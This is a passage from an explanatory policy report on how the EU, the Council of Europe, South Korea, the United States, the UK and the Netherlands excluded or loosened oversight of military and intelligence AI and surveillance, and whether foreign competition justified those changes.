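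China comes up once in the investigation, in an argument against the exclusion. A lawyer with the Parliament's conservative group complained that, because the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell France the data.

The recital and the reported minutes contain an explicit sovereignty argument but no competition argument. Elsewhere, defence companies or ministers may well have cited American or Chinese progress. But even if a minister who approved the text had given a speech linking the exclusion to a rival's progress, competition would be only one reason among several, because the sovereignty argument could support the exclusion on its own.

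### Can national security switch off EU law?

The Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to let governments avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that "the mere fact" that a state acted to protect national security does not free it from its EU law obligations. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling as limiting the national security exception to what governments do entirely by themselves, so that EU law applies once a government involves private companies in a field that EU law regulates.

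On that reading, the words "regardless of the type of entity" conflict with the Court's case law. Vogiatzoglou argues that the case law ranks above the AI Act and would prevail. She also thinks the wording is deliberate, because governments tried in 2021 to add an almost identical clause to a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

A defender of the exclusion can reply that the ruling is about governments that try to escape a law that applies to them. The EU's legislators wrote the exclusion into the AI Act, so a government that relies on it is following the act. The ruling also does not oblige the EU to regulate military AI.

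That answers the objection to a bare appeal to national security, but it is less convincing for private companies. Legislators also wrote national security exclusions into EU data protection laws, and the Court's case law limits those exclusions to purely governmental activity. The AI Act, however, expressly mentions other entities. Judges would find it hard to limit its exclusion to governments through interpretation and might have to set those words aside, which is a bigger step. No such case had reached the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024.

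Even if the exclusion survives, a government's claim that a use serves national security is not final. The European Commission quotes the same line of case law beside its explanation of the exclusion, which suggests that a court could review such a claim. Data protection law also still applies in many cases. Verfassungsblog concludes that an intelligence service must respect EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights if it feeds its software personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected.

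### The Council of Europe's convention

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, many of the same governments were also negotiating an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a separate, larger organisation that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2023, *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech*, published by the digital-rights network EDRi, warned that both sets of negotiators were considering the same exclusions. It called for risk and impact assessments before and during use instead of blanket exemptions. Negotiators could have treated these assessments as a lighter form of oversight, but they adopted the exclusions.

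The Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted in 2024, does not cover national defence. A state may choose not to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

That condition makes the national security clause somewhat narrower than the EU's. According to Verfassungsblog, the official explanatory report lists the obligations that still bind states, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. A person whom an intelligence service has wrongly targeted with AI could therefore still bring a human rights case, at least in theory, though the AI convention would give them nothing extra.

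Vogiatzoglou attributes both the clause and the EU exclusion to states' wish for more freedom in protecting their national security. That motive is closer to the sovereignty argument than to an argument about a rival's technology. This account is a critic's interpretation, which is weaker evidence than a recital in which legislators state their own reasons.

### South Korea

South Korea's general AI law came into force on 22 January 2026. Its drafters modelled it on the EU's act but made it less strict, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), an article by a law professor at Seoul National University. It has a similar exclusion in Article 4(2). According to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the exclusion covers AI that organisations develop or use "solely" for defence or security purposes listed in a presidential decree.

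"Solely" means much the same as "exclusively" in the EU law, but the reference to a decree lets the executive specify which purposes count. The EU has no such list, so whether the exclusion applies there depends on how someone uses the system.

*Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two digital-rights organisations that opposed the exclusion, gives the fullest account of how it entered South Korea's AI law. According to the report, the National Assembly added the exclusion at the request of the National Intelligence Service, the country's main spy agency. The government and the Assembly argued that separate legislation should govern defence and security AI. Chang, Lee and colleagues replied that the general law could have covered such systems until special laws were ready. They considered the exclusion especially dangerous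 because of the agency's history of human rights violations and the army's part in the declaration of martial law in December 2024, weeks before the vote.

The science ministry gave a similar answer when members of the Assembly's judiciary committee disagreed more broadly about the law's scope that month. It told them that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

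Five days after the general law took effect, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate act on defence AI. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reports that its aims include a legal framework and a national strategy for developing such AI. Depending on the checks in the final law, the act could restore some of the oversight that the exclusion removed, or it could be mainly a programme for buying more military AI.

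Legislators did have competition in mind. The law's purpose clause, in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes "strengthening national competitiveness". Chang and colleagues wrote that the government, both main parties and the major newspapers agreed on the need to help the AI industry compete, and they blamed this consensus for the weak duties on companies. But this is again an economic argument for regulating civilian AI more lightly. The only official reason they report for the defence exclusion is that another law should cover defence AI. The intelligence service may have had other reasons that they do not report.

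### How many of the exclusions rest on competition

None of the available reasons for the three exclusions is based on foreign competition. The evidence for this is strongest for the EU, because legislators gave their reasons in the act itself. It is weaker for South Korea and the Council of Europe, because it comes largely from critics.

Three cases are also a small sample. Park lists other general AI laws in Italy, Vietnam and Peru, where lawmakers may have reasoned differently.

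Competition influenced other parts of these laws. Park describes the EU's 2026 amendments as partly a response to a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, and to American criticism that the AI Act was excessive. The amendments changed companies' duties under the act but did not affect national security agencies, because the act had never applied to their work.

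These exclusions do not depend on the claim about China's AI capabilities, so measuring those capabilities cannot show whether the exclusions are justified. It is more relevant to check whether national governments have replaced the safeguards they excluded. The EU's member states had no need to argue about China because they could rely on a treaty that keeps national security outside the EU's authority. An American president who reduces oversight of the armed forces cannot cite a similar limit, because he already has authority over them.

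## How US rules for military and intelligence AI were rewritten, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump both wrote that the United States had to stay ahead of its rivals in military AI. Biden concluded that agencies should adopt AI quickly under new safeguards. Trump withdrew those safeguards in June 2026, having concluded that his predecessors' bureaucracy had held agencies back.

### Separate rules for national security, 2023–2024

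Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, began the split between civilian and national security rules for AI. In March 2024, OMB issued its civilian rules, memorandum M-24-10, which excluded national security systems. OMB based the exclusion on the limits of the order, not on foreign rivals. For the next seven months, military and intelligence AI had no comparable government-wide safeguards, only the policies of individual agencies.

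Biden filled the gap in October 2024 with NSM-25. In the memorandum, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), he warned that without "responsible speed" the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He added that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon put more into research than American developers could match without government help. He used these capability claims to argue for faster visas for AI specialists, more computing power and better protection against foreign spies. In the same memorandum, he ordered safeguards for the agencies' own use of AI.

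The safeguards were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimate.

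Some of these bans were weaker than they sound. Two covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Another stopped agencies from tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency with another reason could still track them.

A second group of uses was "high-impact", including real-time biometric tracking for military action and labelling somebody a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess and test the system much as civilian agencies did, and it was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Somebody not directly involved in development also had to evaluate the system, but only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be another official of the same agency. Agencies could waive these practices too.

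The framework required little public disclosure. Agencies had to publish a list of any categories they added to the banned or high-impact uses, but they could classify parts of that list. The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, an older Pentagon policy.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and OMB replaced its civilian rules that April. NSM-25 and its framework stayed in force for more than another year. The next large change came on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy memo. He had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office.

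The memo left the framework in place but changed how officials should weigh risks when applying any rule that gave them a choice. Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He reasoned that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", so "speed wins".

Hegseth listed American advantages, including computing power, capital markets and combat data that "no other military can replicate", but he did not name a rival, describe a foreign system or estimate the size of the American lead. If those advantages are as large as he suggested, a few months of testing would probably not decide who is ahead. His worry about delay makes more sense for fast-improving commercial models, but slow approval would leave soldiers with old models even if no rival were close.

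He also ordered monthly figures on how quickly the Pentagon's leading AI projects deploy their systems, but none on errors or accidents. Officials who report only their speed have a reason to cut whatever slows them down. One project aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

The memo could not remove oversight that Congress had written into law, such as inspector general audits and reports to congressional committees. But Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the memo's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. Weeks earlier, Congress had moved to add oversight. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records that the annual defence act contains a section on notification of waivers under the directive.

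### The dispute with Anthropic

In the same memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its contract. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, these barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the Pentagon's actions to February and March 2026 and calls them unprecedented.

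Foreign rivals were mostly in the background of this dispute. Hegseth's memo as a whole is about a race, but he objected to company usage policies because they "may limit lawful military applications", a reason that doesn't depend on how close rivals are. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw emerging technology policy, used competitiveness to argue the other side. He asked how the United States would benefit from depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

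### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which includes the framework and its bans and minimum practices. The repeal took effect immediately, but officials had 90 days to write new rules on AI in national security systems.

In the opening section, Trump criticized earlier administrations' bureaucracy and, immediately afterward, rivals' disregard for human oversight. He did not argue that the United States should relax oversight because its rivals have none, though a reader could easily infer it. In the next paragraph, he promised to accelerate "responsibly" and in line with American values.

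Trump also gave no evidence for the claim about rivals. Later in the document, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including any "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States. That work could show how far rivals restrain themselves, but Trump made his claim before ordering it.

In a *Fact Sheet* released on the day of the signing, the White House justified the repeal by calling NSM-25 outdated and saying it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The "ideological mandates" are probably the rules on discrimination and bias. Neither the complaint about mandates nor the one about vendors depends on how advanced a rival is. The fact sheet does mention "technological overmatch against every adversary", but as a general benefit of AI.

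The claim that NSM-25 caused delay is also hard to assess, because officials did not name any system it had held up. The framework gave agencies 180 days to begin following its minimum practices, so those were not due until late April 2025, three months after Biden left office. If they slowed anything, they did so mainly under Trump. His complaint about "previous administrations" may instead refer to older procedures for security approval, contracting or testing, which NSM-25 did not create and its repeal does not remove.

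| | Framework under NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | High-impact AI, in realistic conditions before use | All national security AI, by methods that officials had yet to write |
| Written impact assessment | Required for high-impact AI | Not required |
| Evaluation by someone outside the development team | Required where practicable | Not required |
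| Public information | Lists of categories an agency added | Not required |
| Human role in nuclear decisions | Required | Not mentioned |

NSPM-11's testing duty is broader than the framework's in that it covers all AI in the national security agencies, not just high-impact uses. The White House also ordered a test range and standard test methods. But agencies no longer have to show that a system's benefits outweigh its risks before using it. Other laws or policies may still keep a human in nuclear decisions.

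The memorandum's "accountability" pillar makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI respects the Constitution and privacy law. This makes clear who is to blame for violations, which can make people careful. But those officials run the programmes, so this is not oversight in the sense used here. The pillar gives outsiders no new way to find out whether a commander's unit has misused a system.

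#### Consistency with the civilian rules

Any new outside checks would have to come from the replacement policy on AI in national security systems. The White House told OMB and the interagency committee that handles the security of those systems to write it, and asked for "implementation and reporting requirements". It also told them to make the policy as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with M-25-21, OMB's current civilian memorandum.

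This instruction fits badly with the argument that national security AI needs an exemption because rivals have no rules. If officials copied M-25-21's duties on testing, impact assessment and independent review, they would restore much of what the repeal took away. But NSPM-11 would not prevent them from deciding that very little of the civilian memorandum is appropriate for intelligence agencies and the military.

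#### Vendors

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can keep such a company on for up to a year if its services are necessary, but must report the exception to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days.

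A waiver under NSM-25 released an agency from a safety practice, whereas one under NSPM-11 releases it from the duty to drop a supplier. The White House justified the bar on disabling systems as protection for soldiers, who could be in danger if their software stopped working mid-mission. That is a good reason, and it doesn't depend on whether China is ahead. The bar also requires a company that finds a dangerous fault to get official permission before switching the system off.

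Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the clause settles who controls a system once the military has it. In his assessment with Horowitz, he argues that the clause leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to decide.

### How critics and supporters read it

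In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that NSPM-11 replaced a framework of concrete steps with general promises. It also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many non-citizens too. The phrase cannot take those rights away, and elsewhere NSPM-11 refers to the Constitution without mentioning citizenship. But the phrase might still lead an agency to check a tool's effects only on citizens.

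Horowitz gave a milder verdict in the Council on Foreign Relations' paired assessments. He saw "more continuity than change" and noted that experts from both parties had long wanted commanders to be accountable for AI. But he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy, since accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen was more favourable, writing that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off.

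Nguyen's description fits the text of NSPM-11 better than Pentagon policy. In his January memo, which NSPM-11 did not withdraw, Hegseth makes the trade-off explicitly and tells officials which side to favour. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. NSPM-11 did find support outside the government. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed its updates to military AI policy and its plans to hire more technical staff.

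EPIC and Horowitz disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz compared the two presidents' principles, which are similar, while EPIC compared the steps an agency must take before using a system. Trump removed most of those steps without having a replacement ready.

### After the September deadline

The replacement policy on AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026. Officials have apparently not published it, though they may have issued it privately. The White House told agencies to wait for the new guidance before revising their own policies, so some rules they wrote under NSM-25 may still be in force. People outside the government cannot tell which safeguards apply.

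The classified annex was due on the same day. Biden's NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which covered subjects including countering adversaries' use of AI. The public text of NSPM-11 says only that its annex will deal with "sensitive national security issues". The annex could contain detailed intelligence on rivals or new limits on American systems.

Some outside checks continued. In October 2026 the GAO reported on the Pentagon's AI projects, including ones for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). This weakens the claim that such guidelines caused much delay, at least on the projects that did not follow them.

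The administration has also withheld the framework Trump ordered in June 2026 for testing powerful commercial models. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had led such testing. Both schemes were voluntary for companies, and neither was an exemption for a military system.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether such tests might interfere with America's lead over China, as Trump earlier worried.

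### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The most recent public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), permits weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them, as long as commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

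The directive already allows for speed. Certain defences that work under an operator's supervision, such as a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles, don't need senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive that review for urgent military need. A weapon for defending against drone swarms, the strongest example for the competition argument, might therefore avoid senior review without any new exemption, although it would still need testing.

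The Pentagon does not discuss the reviews, so it is hard to measure how long they take. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review.

People made the competition argument for lethal autonomous weapons well before 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some military leaders think the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do. This argument supports building the weapons, but it would support exempting them from review only if someone showed that reviews would make the American versions arrive too late.

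#### The revision

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. He cited the rapid progress of AI and respect for the chain of command. He left the existing version in place, so its rules on weapons, unlike the framework, did not lapse. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

A revision could tighten the rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system, which might bring more software under review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the main problem as disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is and recommends clearer definitions. Horowitz thought an update made sense given the pace of technical change, but said everything depended on its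 contents.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a quick rewrite would loosen the rules. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers, allies and partners if it shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker reviews risked "friendly fire" and harm to civilians. These harms are military as well as humanitarian, since weapons that hit their own side do not help a country compete with its rivals.

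NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to the Washington debate over AI in warfare, with the update due by early September. No revised version appears to be public. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has moved faster on the weapons themselves. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote in November that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

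#### The targeting doctrine

Around the time of NSPM-11, the military also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg first reported the change in June 2026 after examining internal documents, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Under current rules, humans initiate each action, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency. The doctrine describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It also states that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems.

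These accounts are second-hand and translated, and one comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so the exact wording is uncertain. The revision itself seems to be real, because Sputnik also quotes a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff defending it. He attributed the changes to years of study and lessons learned, and did not mention rivals.

If the accounts are right, the passage gives adversaries' progress and the speed of war as two separate reasons to prepare for full autonomy, although the speed of war also depends partly on what the other side can do. The passage is conditional, so it does not claim that any adversary has advanced far enough that the United States would have to follow. Neither account mentions a test for deciding when that has happened. Without one, an official could cite almost any foreign advance as proof that it had.

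The doctrine concerns how much control operators have, which is different from oversight by people outside the programme, but the two are connected. An operator who must start every attack has a chance to notice that the software has targeted a school bus. In a fully autonomous system nobody has that chance, so testing and review before deployment would have to catch the mistakes that operators can catch today.

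## Surveillance law: rivals and threats as reasons for lighter safeguards

Intelligence agencies in many countries need approval from a judge or an independent commissioner for some kinds of surveillance, and officials complained about slow approval long before they began training AI models. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States have changed the law after such complaints. Officials in the three countries differed greatly in how much weight they gave to foreign rivals, and only the British case is mainly about AI.

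### Bulk personal datasets in the United Kingdom

A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency that holds it. Passport records and telephone directories are typical examples. The definition in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is so broad that it also covers a set of rifle photographs if some of them show recognisable faces.

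Under Part 7 of that act, the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep or examine such a dataset. A minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve it, an arrangement known as the double lock. A class warrant covers all datasets of a certain kind, while a specific warrant covers a single dataset.

Part 7 applies even to datasets that anyone can download, but it binds only the three agencies. Companies and universities mainly have to follow data protection law. This difference mattered more once the agencies took up machine learning, because developers train models on large amounts of varied data and often swap one dataset for another to see what works.

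The barrister David Anderson examined the agencies' complaints at the government's request in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). He found that MI5 took a median of more than three months between 2018 and 2023 to get from identifying a dataset to judicial approval of a new warrant, though adding a dataset to an existing class warrant could be quite quick.

The delay came mainly from the work required before and after judicial approval. Before applying, staff had to search each dataset for sensitive material, often by hand, even if it was huge, disorganised or in a foreign language. After approval, they had to keep the data on specially secured systems and record why each use was necessary. The agencies told Anderson that the double lock itself was "reasonably efficient", and he ranked it as the "least problematic" of five issues. Still, the agencies did some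 of the earlier work only because they had to prepare an application.

MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying administration, without a change in the law. Anderson encouraged this but concluded that the agencies could not reform the basic process much further, because the act required most of the work.

Anderson learned that neither ministers nor commissioners had ever refused to renew one of these warrants. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by IPCO, the watchdog to which the commissioners belong, they refused one of 90 class warrants that year and none of 69 specific ones. Such a low refusal rate can support either side, since it may mean that the judges add little or that the agencies prepare careful applications because they know a judge will read them. The rate does not measure delay, since an application that took three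 months to approve still counts as approved.

### What the agencies said they had lost

GCHQ and MI5 wrote several examples for publication with the review. In one, GCHQ analysts were trying to identify people who sexually abuse children and had received a large dataset from a partner agency. A trained model could have cut the processing time by more than 95%. A developer outside the intelligence agencies could have acquired the public training data in hours and trained the model in weeks. GCHQ would have needed weeks just to obtain the data, which made a purpose-built model impractical for an urgent operation.

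MI5 described an urgent investigation into extreme right-wing terrorism in which it wanted to find a particular symbol in a large number of images. An ordinary web search returned plenty of pictures for training a model. But some might have shown people, so MI5 would have had to treat the pictures as a bulk personal dataset. Analysts instead searched the investigation's images by hand, which took them away from other investigations.

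Another GCHQ example comes closest to an argument about foreign competition. GCHQ was researching a tool for disrupting terrorist activity and needed a widely used public dataset to train the model. While it was meeting the legal requirements, it was "beaten to the development and deployment of the capability by others". GCHQ did not say who the others were. In the same case study it described itself as in a "constant race" with many others, including "states with vast resources", so it may have meant a foreign government, although the tool was intended for use against terrorists.

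The agencies wrote these accounts in support of a change they wanted, and gave too little detail for an outsider to check them. Anderson's team, however, had security clearance, spent long periods at all three agencies and checked many of the claims against real operations. He called the operational arguments "compelling". The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International told him that the existing safeguards were already inadequate. Privacy International also argued that no new technology since 2016 had stopped Part 7 from meeting its aims.

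### How much the British case depended on rivals

In its 2023 report on the act, the Home Office linked the reform to the government's wish to adapt to "systemic competition" and to threats from states and other groups. Anderson went further, writing that intelligence work was moving from terrorism towards "a slow-motion struggle between states for global supremacy", in which illiberal regimes were trying to exploit technology by every possible means. He also warned that time spent authorising training data could remove a model's "comparative advantage".

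Competition is therefore one reason among several. The record also contains the abuse and terrorism cases, the difficulty of sharing data with the armed forces and companies, and the demands on staff time, which could have supported the change on their own. Anderson put the international situation last of his four reasons for supporting it.

The review contains no estimate of how advanced Russia or China is in AI for intelligence work, and no claim about what rules their agencies follow when they train models. Anderson looked at the United States, Canada and Australia for comparison, and found no consensus among them that public datasets need rules as strict as Part 7's. The agencies mostly compared themselves with companies and other government departments. They complained that their partners had more freedom than they did, which is easier to verify than a claim about China.

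### What Part 7A changed

The agencies proposed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and public records. A senior manager outside the applicant's line of management would approve each dataset. Staff would no longer have to search it thoroughly for sensitive material or justify every use in writing.

Anderson supported the lighter rules, but not approval by the agencies alone. He reasoned that however fair the agencies tried to be, they would always have an interest in putting a dataset under the lighter rules, so a judicial commissioner should check that it belonged there. To save time, commissioners could approve whole categories in advance, and the agencies could then add most datasets immediately. Approval for a dataset outside those categories would take a few days, but in an emergency the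 agency could start using it at once.

Anderson accepted that delay was doing serious harm but still found a way to keep a judge involved, so the fourth premise of the competition argument, that nothing lighter would work, fails here.

Parliament adopted much of Anderson's plan in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, most of which came into force that October. Its new Part 7A requires a judicial commissioner to approve categories of datasets and any individual datasets outside them. The agencies make the initial decision, although he had wanted a minister to authorise the categories.

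MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their bulk datasets would qualify for the lighter rules, and GCHQ estimated closer to 8% for its own. Anderson noted that the shares might grow well beyond these estimates once an easier route existed.

The act also added oversight of datasets that the agencies could search but that somebody else held, which Part 7 had never covered. The new Part 7B requires a double-lock warrant for these, although IPCO expects it will often be technically impossible or too risky for inspectors to audit what the agencies looked at.

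### First reports on Part 7A

Early reports are mostly about which datasets belong under the lighter rules. Shortly before Part 7A came into force, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, and IPCO raised concerns about the definitions. They also discussed "at some length" whether an agency's plans for a dataset should affect its classification. A draft code of practice had suggested that they could, for example when an agency was building and testing machine learning models.

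IPCO agreed that the purpose was relevant, but added that training a model does not necessarily make a dataset less private and might even suggest that it is more private. For example, if an agency downloads a million public photographs, the privacy of people in the background matters far more if the agency is training a model to recognise faces than if it is training one to spot rifles.

The Home Office encouraged public authorities to follow the draft codes from October 2024, before it had finished consulting on them. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, raised concerns about this but recognised strong operational reasons for it. The government published the final version, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the following June.

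IPCO's warrant statistics for 2024 have no separate count for Part 7A, which had been in force for less than three months. To judge whether the change helped, outsiders would need to know how many datasets the agencies have moved to the lighter rules and how long approval now takes, compared with three months under the old rules.

Leveson's next annual report, published in October 2026, raised a different problem. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ has lost track of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable media, some of which may hold data it obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached an adversary. But secure storage was one of the Part 7 requirements that the agencies had found burdensome, and the lost devices are a reason to be careful about relaxing it. The underlying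 issues had first come up several years earlier, which also shows how slowly later audits can work.

Part 7A regulates which data an agency may keep and examine, but does much less to regulate what the agency does with a finished model. Anderson suggested that future law might have to focus more on how agencies use data. In November 2026, Privacy International concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that the Investigatory Powers Act still left "serious gaps" in the regulation of AI. The group thought the agencies were probably using AI for translation, summaries and profiling, among other tasks.

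### The Dutch act on states that hack

The Netherlands moved some checks from before an operation to during it. Under its 2017 intelligence law, a minister and then an independent panel, the TIB, had to approve hacking and several other intrusive methods before the intelligence services could use them. A second body, the CTIVD, supervised the services' operations but mostly could not order a halt to them.

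Ministers argued that this system was too slow against hackers working for states such as China and Russia. These hackers keep moving between servers, many of which belong to unsuspecting third parties, and the services could lose them while waiting for permission to follow. A temporary act, in force since July 2024, makes it easier for the services to follow the same hackers to new servers under an existing approval. In exchange, the CTIVD gained the power to halt such an operation and have the data destroyed. The services' side can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

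The ministers' reasoning combines a threat argument with a delay claim. Although the act's full title refers to countries with an "offensive cyber programme", the reasoning doesn't depend on competition with them. It would still make sense if their technology were ten years behind, because a hacker with old tools can also steal secrets and switch servers. The delay claim is fairly strong, because each time the hackers move, the wait for approval starts again, as in the earlier example of air defences and drone swarms.

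The TIB has generally refused only a small percentage of requests. Like the British figures, this refusal rate does not show whether approval was fast enough. It also excludes operations the services never proposed because they expected a refusal or knew approval would come too late.

Bert Hubert, the technical expert on the TIB, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Supervision during an operation depends on somebody noticing a mistake in time. The CTIVD can have wrongly collected data destroyed, but it cannot undo damage to a bystander's server. But a supervisor who watches an operation may learn more about its risks than a panel that sees only the request.

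AI plays a small part in the Dutch case. The services analyse large datasets automatically, but ministers argued for speed mainly because hackers change servers. The act lasts four years, so lawmakers have until mid-2028 to decide what should replace it.

### Section 702 and the claims of 2007

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government obtain foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court once a year to approve a certification that sets out its procedures for choosing targets and handling the data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

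The agencies inevitably also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Opponents of the current system mainly want these searches to require a warrant.

The law grew out of complaints in 2007 that individual court orders took too long. Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, and other officials cited the kidnapping of three American soldiers in Iraq that May. Because the suspected kidnappers' communications passed through equipment in the United States, the National Security Agency needed authority under FISA to intercept them, which took almost ten hours to get.

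A timeline released that September showed that officials began discussing the surveillance at 10 a.m. and started it at 7:38 p.m. Government lawyers spent hours deciding whether they had enough evidence and then looking for somebody senior enough to sign. They were not waiting for a judge, because in an emergency the attorney general could approve surveillance first and apply to the court later. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who was away from Washington, eventually gave his approval.

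FISA still contributed to the delay, since without it the government would not have needed the evidence or the signature. But the government spent most of the time on internal preparation, as MI5 did years later. A better system for reaching the attorney general might have saved several hours without removing the court from the process.

That September, McConnell also told senators that the Protect America Act, a temporary law Congress had passed only weeks earlier, had helped uncover a bomb plot in Germany. He withdrew the claim within days because the agencies had obtained the information under the old rules. Congress nevertheless made the broader powers more durable by enacting Section 702 in 2008.

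### The warnings of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Before one deadline, Representative Mike Flood feared that "there will be blood on our hands" if the programme was not in place by the next morning, according to Fox News' *FISA showdown*. Congress then put off the expiry until 12 June.

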